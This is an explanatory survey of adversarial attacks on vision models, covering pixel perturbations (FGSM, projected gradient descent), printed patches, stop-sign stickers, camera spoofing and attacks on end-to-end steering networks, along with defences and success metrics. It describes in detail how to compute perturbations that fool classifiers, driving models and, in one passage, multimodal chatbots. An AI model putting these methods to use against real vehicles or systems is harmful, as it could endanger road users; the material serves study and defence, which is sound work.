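# Adversarial attacks on digital images, physical objects and end-to-end driving models compared

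## The three kinds of attack and where each enters a driving system

An adversarial attack deliberately changes the input of a machine-learning model so that the model makes a mistake. The change is called an adversarial perturbation. In the best-known cases, a perturbation too faint for a person to notice makes the model mislabel a photograph. According to the overview by the US standards agency NIST (2025), two research groups independently found in 2013 that they could compute such perturbations by following gradients, which means working out which small change to each pixel raises the model's error fastest. Others later printed perturbations and stuck them on real objects, with road signs an early choice, and attacks on whole driving systems came after that.

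Unlike a photograph, a car moves, so a model's wrong answer can change where the car goes and therefore what its camera records next. A wrong answer can also have no effect, because the system has other chances to produce the right one.

### From the scene to the steering and back

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, trace a camera signal through two small research cars that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. Light from the scene passes through the lens to the sensor, which records a 640 by 480 pixel colour image thirty times a second. Software keeps the bottom half, where the road is, shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the values. From this, a neural network predicts the coordinates of a point in the image that the car should head for. A simple controller converts the horizontal coordinate into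 a steering angle, and the motors receive a new command every 50 milliseconds. The car moves three to seven centimetres between frames, so each image shows the road from a slightly different place. A full-size car has more sensors and a much larger network, but the order is the same: scene, lens and sensor, digital image, model, steering command, new position, next image.

An attacker can interfere at three points before the input reaches the model. A physical attack changes the scene before the camera records it, with a sticker, a painted line or, in one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a projector that casts false lane lines onto the track. Sensor interference disturbs the camera or the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) while it records, without changing the scene. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulate sound waves that blur the picture by upsetting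 the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser, and electromagnetic signals that put coloured strips across it. A digital attack edits the image after the camera has recorded it. Nguyen and colleagues edit the pixels after the image has been cropped and shrunk, immediately before it enters the network, so those steps cannot remove the perturbation. They also tamper with the steering messages that leave the network, which sabotages the car without fooling the model.

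Surveys classify these attacks differently. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) calls attacks physical if they occur before the camera captures the image and digital if they occur after, and it counts a transparent film on the lens as physical. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research, classes the same film as a sensor attack. *A comprehensive survey of physical adversarial vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they are deployed in the real world, a simulator or the digital world. A practical reason to treat sensor interference separately is that it requires different equipment. An attacker can make a sticker with a printer, but needs a sound source to blur a camera from outside and access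 to the car's computers to edit its images.

Digital and physical attacks also have different formulas. A digital attack feeds the model x + δ, where x is the clean image and δ is a perturbation kept smaller than a limit ε so that nobody notices it. For a physical attack, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, replace this with x + R(M(δ), c). M is manufacture, in which a printer turns the pattern into an object and loses some detail. R is re-sampling, in which a camera photographs the object under conditions c, which include light, weather, distance and angle. The pattern has to work after both steps, and the attacker does not choose c. Faint perturbations rarely survive, so most physical attackers don't try to make the pattern invisible. Many use an adversarial patch, a printed or pasted pattern that is limited in area but not in content.

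### From a label to a driving command

The possible effects of a perturbation depend on the model's output. A classifier takes a whole image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign". An object detector finds the objects in a larger scene, draws a box around each and attaches a label with a confidence score. NIST explains that detectors are harder to fool because the attacker has to defeat the classification in many candidate boxes of different sizes. The two basic attacks on a detector are hiding attacks, which stop a real object from being detected, and appearing attacks, which make the detector report an object where there is none.

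In a modular driving system, detection is followed by several other stages. Tracking links the detections of an object across frames, prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. These later stages can correct for a detection error, as when a tracker keeps track of a sign that the detector has lost for a few frames, but they can also make the error worse. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, describes a case in which an attacker uses laser pulses to make a lidar report a vehicle that does not exist. With current equipment, it is difficult to place this false vehicle close enough to trigger hard braking. It is easier to place one at medium range and move it over many frames. The prediction stage may then extend its path into a collision course, causing the planner to brake.

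An end-to-end driving model maps sensor input directly to steering and speed, or to a planned path. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term once meant a network from camera to steering wheel, but now also covers systems with internal stages for detection, mapping and prediction. These systems count as end-to-end because their developers train the stages with the final driving plan as the goal. A network that outputs only a steering angle has no "stop sign" label for an attacker to change, so an attack on it has to change the steering.

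End-to-end driving is no longer a side issue in this field. In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that industry-grade systems were predominantly modular and that end-to-end designs existed only for demonstration. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) report in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera input to vehicle actuation with a single neural network, and that Rivian and NVIDIA have published plans to move in the same direction.

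### What the attacker knows, can reach and wants

"Access" covers two separate things: knowledge of the model, and a way into the signal path.

A white-box attack assumes the most knowledge, since the attacker knows the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can compute gradients through it. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights. Some black-box attackers can still query the model by submitting inputs and reading either confidence scores or just the final label. Against classifiers, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Other attackers cannot query the model at all, as Sahu and colleagues assume. They can still try a transfer attack, in which they design the perturbation on a substitute model and use it on the target in the hope that both models make similar mistakes. In a gray-box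 attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

Two thirds of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' survey assumed white-box knowledge. This assumption favours the attacker, because carmakers keep their networks confidential. But Chi, Msahli and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* that an attacker may find an open-source model that does the same job, or may buy the same car.

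Digital attacks require the most access to the signal path. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker has already broken into the car's software. In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024), the attacker exploits a vulnerability in one of the car's control units to get onto the network between the camera and the driver-assistance computer. The attacker still does not have time to capture the current frame, edit it and send it on before the computer needs it, but can alter parts of the previous frame and insert them into the current frame's stream. Physical attacks do not need this access. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists patches, printed signs and light sources as cheap tools that work without access to the model or its training pipeline.

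A digital attack is therefore the easiest to compute and probably the hardest to deliver. Someone who already controls the car's internal network could falsify the steering commands directly, so a real criminal would probably have little reason to alter pixels. Digital experiments are still useful because they measure how badly a model can fail when nothing hinders the attacker. NIST gives this worst-case testing as the main reason to study white-box attacks. An attack can also require access to the model but not to the car. For example, an engineer with full knowledge of a model may need weeks to design a sticker that anyone can then paste on a sign.

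A targeted attack aims for a specific wrong output chosen in advance, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. In driving, a targeted attack might try to make the car take a particular wrong turn, while an untargeted one might aim for any departure from the lane.

### Three domains and four demands

*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) divides adversarial attacks into three domains. In the image domain, the attacker alters the pixels of a picture. In the physical domain, the attacker alters an object, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign. In the end-to-end driving domain, the target is a model that turns camera images into driving commands, and the attacker alters the road scene to make the model drive badly.

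Boloor and colleagues require four things of an attack on an end-to-end driving model: it must modify the physical environment, be simple to carry out, look unsuspicious, and have a physical effect, such as a lane violation or a collision. They considered carefully engineered perturbations too complicated, while studies of the simpler sticker attacks had measured only whether the model's prediction was wrong. They proposed painting black lines on the road. The lines are in plain view, but Boloor and colleagues call them unsuspicious because they resemble skid marks or construction markings and would confuse few human drivers.

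The three domains are defined by different criteria. Image and physical attacks differ in where the change enters the signal path, while the end-to-end domain is set apart by the system under attack and the result that counts. A painted line used against an end-to-end model enters at the same point as a sticker used in a physical attack. An attacker can also edit the pixels that reach an end-to-end model, as Sahu and colleagues test. Such an attack fails the first of the four demands by definition, even though the car may still crash. The scheme also leaves out sensor interference. It is right to insist on the fourth demand, however, because an error inside a model is not the same as an accident on the road.

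### Open loop and closed loop

Whether experimenters can observe a physical effect depends on the test's design. In an open-loop test, they run the model on recorded scenes, so its output does not change the next input. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a real vehicle, the model's output moves the car and so changes what the camera records next.

An attacker paints a line on the road only once, but it appears in many frames, and its position in each depends on how the car steered in the earlier ones. A small early error may grow because, as Guan and colleagues explain, a car that strays from the path of the human drivers it was trained on enters situations that were rare in its training data, and its errors compound. The error may also fade as the car passes the line and steers back. An open-loop test cannot show which outcome would occur, because it scores the model only along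 the recorded route.

Closed-loop tests also have weaknesses. Their results depend on the simulator's physics and on the controller that carries out the plan, and *DriveE2E* (2025) adds that the simulated traffic may behave unrealistically. *DriveE2E* instead has the other vehicles follow recorded real trajectories while the simulator generates the test car's view, but those vehicles then never react to the test car.

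### Seventy per cent of what?

Studies this varied can be compared by what the attacker changes, what access the attacker is assumed to have, and what the experimenters count as a failure.

The last question causes the most confusion, because results in different units all appear as percentages. A frame-level success rate is the share of images or video frames in which the model errs. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), for example, counts an image only if the model labels it correctly without the attack and wrongly with it. A system-level success rate is the share of drives or sign encounters in which the whole system fails. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, count the simulated runs in which the car crosses the stop line. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which tests commercial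 cars, counts sign encounters. An attack on a stop sign succeeds if the car has not displayed the sign to its driver by the time it passes the sign.

Some simulator studies report a driving score instead of a success rate, and a fall in that score doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. Sahu and colleagues calculate the score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5, so a car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50.

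An invented example shows the difference between counting frames, approaches and car models. Ten car models each drive past a doctored stop sign ten times, and each approach lasts 100 frames. A car stops if its detector reports the sign in any of the last 30 frames, and a car model "fails" if it runs the sign at least once.

| What happens | Frames with the sign missed | Drives that run the sign | Car models that fail |
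|---|---|---|---|
| On every drive, the detector misses the sign in the first 70 frames and finds it in the last 30 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Each model misses the sign in the last 30 frames, and only there, on seven of its ten drives | 21% | 70% | 100% |
| Seven models miss the sign in the last 30 frames, and only there, on one drive each | 2.1% | 7% | 70% |

Each row contains a 70% figure that could appear in a headline as "70% success". In the first row, the attack endangers nobody. In the second, most cars run the sign even though the detector works in four out of five frames. In the third, an attack on a randomly chosen car would usually fail.

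The first row is close to a result from Wang and colleagues, who tested an attack that defeated the detector in 71.2% of frames but caused no stop-sign violation in any simulated run. Few researchers could have noticed such a gap, because most had not tested a whole driving system. When Shen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, 25.4% of the works had done so. Among works on camera-based object detection, the figure was 7.4%.

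## Experiments that change the pixels of a digital image

In most experiments on digital images, the attacker may change every pixel, but only by up to a fixed amount ε, called the perturbation budget. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the image and ‖δ‖∞, the max norm, is the largest change to any single value in it. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Models usually receive these values rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight of the original steps, about 3% of the range.

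The budget is a rough measure of what a person would overlook. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel exceeds the budget at every sharp edge, though hardly anyone would notice. But researchers can easily check whether an image stays within the budget, and they can use it to compare models.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set out to explain why such small changes work at all. An image file with 256 brightness levels discards any finer detail, so a sensible classifier ought to give the same answer before and after a change smaller than one level. Their explanation of why classifiers fail to do so begins with a very simple model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Its score for an image x is w·x. When the attacker adds δ, the score becomes w·x + w·δ, so the attacker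 wants w·δ to be as large as the budget permits. The best choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative:

δ = ε · sign(w)

Every term of w·δ then raises the score. With n values in the image and a mean absolute weight of m, the score rises by ε·m·n. The limit ε on the change to each pixel is the same in a larger image, but more pixels contribute to the rise.

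An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Nguyen and colleagues used in their research cars, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the attack shifts the score by about 47. If the score is the log-odds of a label, a shift of about 5 is enough to take the model from 92% confidence in the right answer to 8%. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight had a magnitude of 0.01 and the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, the score would typically move by about 0.12.

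Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the common designs behave almost linearly around any given image, since developers choose designs that are easy to train. The attacker can then replace the weights with the gradient of the loss J, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the model's weights and y is the correct label. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, gives the gradient for every pixel. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a shallow classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images at an ε of 0.25. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

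The same paper contains the best-known picture in the field. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a fast gradient sign step with an ε of 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look identical. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change affected only the 32-bit numbers that entered the network and was too small to alter the 8-bit image. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that an ordinary PNG file cannot store it. An attacker therefore could not have carried out this attack by swapping picture files or by putting something in front of a camera.

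### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method extrapolates from the slope at the original image to the edge of the perturbation budget. If the slope changes along the way, the attacker gets a weaker perturbation than the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. After they trained a network on adversarial examples, it erred on 17.9% of the examples computed on the network itself, but on 19.6% of those computed on the undefended network. The attack with full knowledge of the defended network must therefore have missed better perturbations. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) concludes that, in general, the one-step method underestimates the worst case.

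The usual remedy is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made their main tool. It replaces the single large step with many small ones:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

L is again the loss, α is the step size, and Π is projection, which moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the limit.

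1. Change each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the resulting image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value is now more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, a fixed number of times.

On the scale from 0 to 255, with ε at 8 and α at 2, a pixel value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it climbs in steps of two to 127 and then stops at the limit of 128. For a targeted attack, the attacker runs the same loop but lowers the loss for the desired wrong label.

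Nobody can check every image within the budget, so this loop might miss the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual images and reached almost the same loss each time. They conjecture that no attack based on gradients alone will do much better. The similar results are good evidence that the loop gets close to the worst case, but they don't rule out a few isolated, more harmful perturbations that the search never finds.

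The main defence, adversarial training, uses the same loop. The developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty. Testing only the one-step attack would have overestimated the network's accuracy under the twenty-step attack by about ten points.

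### Robust classifiers in 2026

Weak tests have misled researchers about how well defences work. Defensive distillation, an early defence, seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, until *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three attacks that succeeded against it every time. Researchers therefore now rely on a common test, the *RobustBench* benchmark. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model labels it correctly under every attack.

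Without a defence, accuracy under such attacks is essentially zero. On the RobustBench leaderboard of late 2020, a CIFAR-10 network with standard training had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack. Newer and larger models are also vulnerable without a defence. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three sizes of a general-purpose vision model on finding matching photographs of landmarks. An attack with a budget of only 3/255 reduced the retrieval score of all three to below 1.6%.

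Adversarially trained models do much better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with the best ordinary classifiers. The leading models' results were as follows.

| Test set and budget | Leader, clean images | Leader, attacked images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
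| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger ones. "Attacked images" includes pictures that the model misclassifies even without an attack. On ImageNet, the attack lowers the leader's accuracy by about 17 points, which is roughly one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. The defence also lowers accuracy on unattacked images, where the leader trails the best ordinary model by 12 points. Part of that gap is due to architecture, since the average robust ImageNet model trails ordinary models of the same or a similar design by 8.5 points.

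These figures are current, but all three leaders come from a single 2024 method, and Bunzel found no model on RobustBench from after 2024. The leaderboard is not exhaustive, and a few very large models trained on web-scale data have done better on ImageNet. Still, for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues selected four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers and listed accuracies of 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images.

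Progress on CIFAR-10 has also slowed. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, the best model of late 2020 scored 65.87%, and the current leader scores 75.28%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% with 300 million synthetic training images and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. In their small study of human viewers, people also agreed with the original label for only about 90% of the attacked images, because the attack had altered the rest so much that the label no longer fitted. A change of 8/255 is therefore not always invisible at 32 by 32 pixels, and 100% is the wrong target. They estimated that reaching the human level through scale alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of the time.

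A high robustness score also measures resistance only to changes within the budget. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two robust classifiers confidently gave different labels, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched the human choice about half the time, but this is largely a result of the design, because exactly one of the two matches the person's choice on every trial. The better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. Their labels matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

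### Reaching the pixels and the model

The attacker needs access to the image file or the camera feed, and enough time to compute a perturbation for each image. The signs in δ come from the gradient at one image, so each new video frame requires a new calculation. At thirty frames a second, the attacker has 33 milliseconds per frame, which may be enough for a single gradient step but not for a long search.

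A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient but can try to work out how to change the image from the model's outputs. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls such an attack score-based if it uses confidence scores and decision-based if it uses only the final label. With scores, the attacker can make a small random change and keep it if confidence in the correct label drops. The Square attack does this with square-shaped changes.

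*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries and decision-based attacks need thousands, though the number varies with the model and the perturbation budget. In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025), the Square attack needed 401 queries on average against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and succeeded on 99.8% of images with a budget of 0.05, about 13/255. An attacker can easily send that many queries to a web service, but they are nearly useless against a moving car, because every query must use the same image and the camera never records the same image twice. The attacker would have to run the queries beforehand on a copy of the system.

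A transfer attack needs no queries, but its success depends on the substitute model. Mądry and colleagues measured this with the seven-step attack on their defended CIFAR-10 network, which had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images. Perturbations computed on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Those computed on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and those computed on a network of the same design trained without the defense reduced it only to 86.0%.

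Attackers can succeed more often by optimising against several substitute models at once. *One Attack to Fool Them All*, a September 2026 paper on chatbots that accept images, uses three. Optimisation takes about 245 seconds per image, and the attack succeeds 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 60.0% to 74.9% for versions with one or two substitutes. *ADVEDM* (2025) reports a drop of roughly 20% for one of its methods and 30% for the other when the attacker has no knowledge of the target instead of partial knowledge.

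Keeping a model's weights secret is poor protection. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), two transfer attacks developed only on openly available substitute models succeeded at least 98% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10 and four times the usual one for ImageNet, so these success rates are not comparable with the RobustBench figures.

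### From labels to steering angles

In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) tested pixel attacks on steering networks. They used 33,608 road images, each paired with the steering angle when it was taken, from a contest run by the online school Udacity.

Their attacker knows the whole model and has taken over one of the car's control units, which it uses to send false camera images over the CAN bus, the internal network that links these units and does not check who sent a message. This route is doubtful because a classic CAN bus carries at most one megabit per second, while uncompressed colour video at 640 by 480 pixels and thirty frames a second needs more than 200 megabits per second. An attacker would more plausibly target the camera's own connection, but the work on camera spoofing showed that there is no time to edit the current frame there.

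Chernikova and colleagues first simplified the task to choosing between three labels, left, straight and right. They adapted an attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness*, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label instead of keeping the change within a fixed limit. The attack measures a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. For each of 300 images, they tried to produce both wrong labels. On the smaller of two networks, a length of 0.82 was enough for every attempt to succeed. Spread over the 49,152 values of a 128 by 128 pixel image, a change of that length averages less than one brightness level per value.

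The larger network, which follows a design by NVIDIA, required a change of length 121.01, and Chernikova and colleagues suggest that its complexity made it more robust. The figure is hard to accept because they specify pixel values between 0 and 1. On that scale, a change of that length would alter a typical value by more than half the full range and ruin the picture, yet they describe the altered images as very similar to the originals, only darker. They may have measured the two networks on different scales. Either way, the comparison is weak evidence that larger steering networks resist attacks better.

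The second experiment kept the steering angle as a number. The attackers looked for a small δ that makes the squared error (F(x + δ) − y)² large, where F(x + δ) is the predicted angle and y the true one. Across 100 images, the attack multiplied the squared error by 2.4 at the median, by more than 20 for one image in ten, and by 69 in the worst case. Because the error is squared, a 69-fold increase means that the error in the angle grew only about eight times. The largest squared error under attack was 0.014, calculated with angles divided by 25. This corresponds to an error of about 3 degrees, compared with about 1 degree without the attack. (One caption gives 0.05 for a single image, which would be 5.6 degrees.) In the printed example, the prediction changes from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees, which makes a left turn about half as sharp.

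Whether a car would leave the road depends on how long the steering error lasts. If these are the angles of the front wheels, the axles are 2.7 metres apart and the car travels at 10 metres per second, an error on one frame puts the car less than a millimetre off its line by the next frame. An error that lasts a full second puts it about 65 centimetres off, which uses up most of the free space beside it in an ordinary lane. To cause the longer error, the attacker has to fool the network on thirty frames in a row.

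Chernikova and colleagues could not find out whether that is possible or whether the car would recover, because their test was open-loop. Timing is another obstacle, since their attack on the three-label task took about 5 seconds per image for the smaller network and 25 for the larger. A car moving at 10 metres per second would cover 50 and 250 metres in those times. Faster hardware and a one-step method would shorten the delay. Later researchers have used the same approach to attack planners that output a whole path.

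## Experiments with printed signs, stickers and other objects

An attacker who edits pixels can compute a new perturbation for each video frame, but one who sticks a printed pattern on a road sign has to fool the model over many frames with the same pattern, even though the printer and camera alter it.

### What a printer and a camera destroy

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how much less effective attacks become when the images are printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, a standard image classifier, then printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Codes in the corners of each page let software straighten the picture and crop out each image. They compared the fast gradient sign method with two iterative attacks, one of which pushes the classifier towards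 the label to which it assigns the lowest probability. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images and changed each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photographed printouts | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

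The model labelled some images correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The destruction rate is the share of these images that the model labelled correctly again once they were printed and photographed. Accuracy on photographs of unperturbed printouts was between 71% and 80%.

The attack that worked best on digital images was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues explain that iterative attacks rely on subtler combinations of exact pixel values, which printing and photographing disrupt. Their tests with simulated distortions fit this explanation. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and ordinary iterative perturbations, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% to 90% of the iterative ones. Even when they kept only images that had fooled the model digitally with at least 80% confidence,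 the model correctly labelled 87.5% of the least-likely-label images in the photographs.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment with an iPhone 13 Pro and reports worse results for the attacker. Ordinary one-step and iterative perturbations, with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, failed after printing, and the printer degraded them more than the camera did. The perturbations worked when the attack computed its loss from the model's predictions on photographs of the prints, in many cases reducing accuracy to zero. Faint perturbations can therefore survive printing if the attacker optimises them for the printer and camera in use, but an attacker on a public road doesn't choose the camera.

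### The moving-camera objection

Kurakin and colleagues photographed the printed page almost straight on with a phone, but a car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that this variation removes most of the danger. They reasoned that a perturbation that works at one distance fails at others, so a car will recognize the sign in most frames and will still stop if it takes a majority vote over recent frames.

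Researchers perturbed 100 photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a widely used object detector, with a very large perturbation budget of 51/255. They then photographed A4 printouts from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those perturbed by the iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference. They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove a car towards it. YOLO rarely missed these perturbed signs, and the only wrong label it gave was "sports ball", in two frames.

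The test at 1.5 metres is weak evidence because YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs at that distance, which left few detections for the attack to prevent. One-step perturbations computed on a traffic-sign classifier worked better from further away. With them, the detection rate was 70% of the rate for clean signs at half a metre but only 23% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarser pattern, which is easier to see from a distance.

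The bigger limitation is that they computed each pattern for a single view. Their experiments show that ordinary digital perturbations fail in front of a moving camera, but not whether an attacker could design a pattern for many views at once, a question they raised themselves.

### Expectation over transformation

An answer came in the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, on which most later physical attacks build. Instead of optimising the pattern for one image, the attacker optimises its average effect over a whole range of random views:

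maximise over x′:  E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

Here x is the object's original texture and x′ the altered one. T is the range of viewing conditions, t is one condition drawn from it at random, and t(x′) is the image the camera would record under that condition. P(y* | t(x′)) is the model's confidence in the attacker's chosen label y*. The second term penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour system in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

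The attacker cannot compute the average over all possible views, so each step of the optimisation uses a sample:

1. Draw a batch of random views. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 at a time and varied the camera distance, the object's position and rotation, the lighting and the background colour. For objects they meant to print, they also varied camera noise and the printer's colour errors.
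2. Render the object with the current texture in each view.
3. Compute the gradient of the formula with respect to the texture, averaged over the batch.
4. Change the texture slightly in that direction, and repeat with new views.

The logarithm penalises views in which the attack fails. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a confidence of 99% in one view and 1% in two others, while a second pattern gives it 60% in all three. The average log confidence is about −3.1 for the first pattern and −0.5 for the second, so the optimisation favours the second, which works moderately well in every view.

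Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered textures and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled the turtle "rifle", the randomly chosen target, in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. Without the altered textures, it had recognised both objects every time. The experiment shows that a perturbation can still work when the viewpoint changes, though only for a classifier whose weights the attackers knew. A wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object.

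Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, stopped trying to keep the change small. Their patch p replaces part of the picture completely, and they choose it by

maximise over p:  E_{x,t,l} [ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a rotation or rescaling t. The background image is now part of the random sample, so the finished patch works in scenes its designer has never seen, and anyone can download and print it. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence.

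Brown and colleagues did not adjust the patch's colours for printing. On a phone app whose model they had not used to train the patch, it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. They explained that a classifier returns a single label, and the patch determines that label if it stands out more than anything else. They expected a detector, however, to report a toaster at the patch and still identify the other objects correctly. In a road scene, that would be an appearing attack, and hiding a stop sign needs a different design.

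### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known physical experiment is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered a real stop sign with black and white stickers. An attacker cannot change the background behind a sign, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. They added both limits to the optimisation:

minimise over δ:  λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E_{xᵢ} [ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

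M is a mask, a grid of ones where a sticker may go and zeros everywhere else. The images xᵢ include real photographs of signs, taken from different distances and angles and in different light, as well as artificially altered ones. Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match each image. J is the loss for the target label, which was "speed limit 45". To place the mask, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few spots, and then put the stickers on those spots.

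The non-printability score (NPS) comes from earlier work on printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies the distances to all the colours the printer can produce, then adds up the results. A printable colour adds nothing to the score because its distance to itself is zero. If a printer could produce only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey (0.5) would add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

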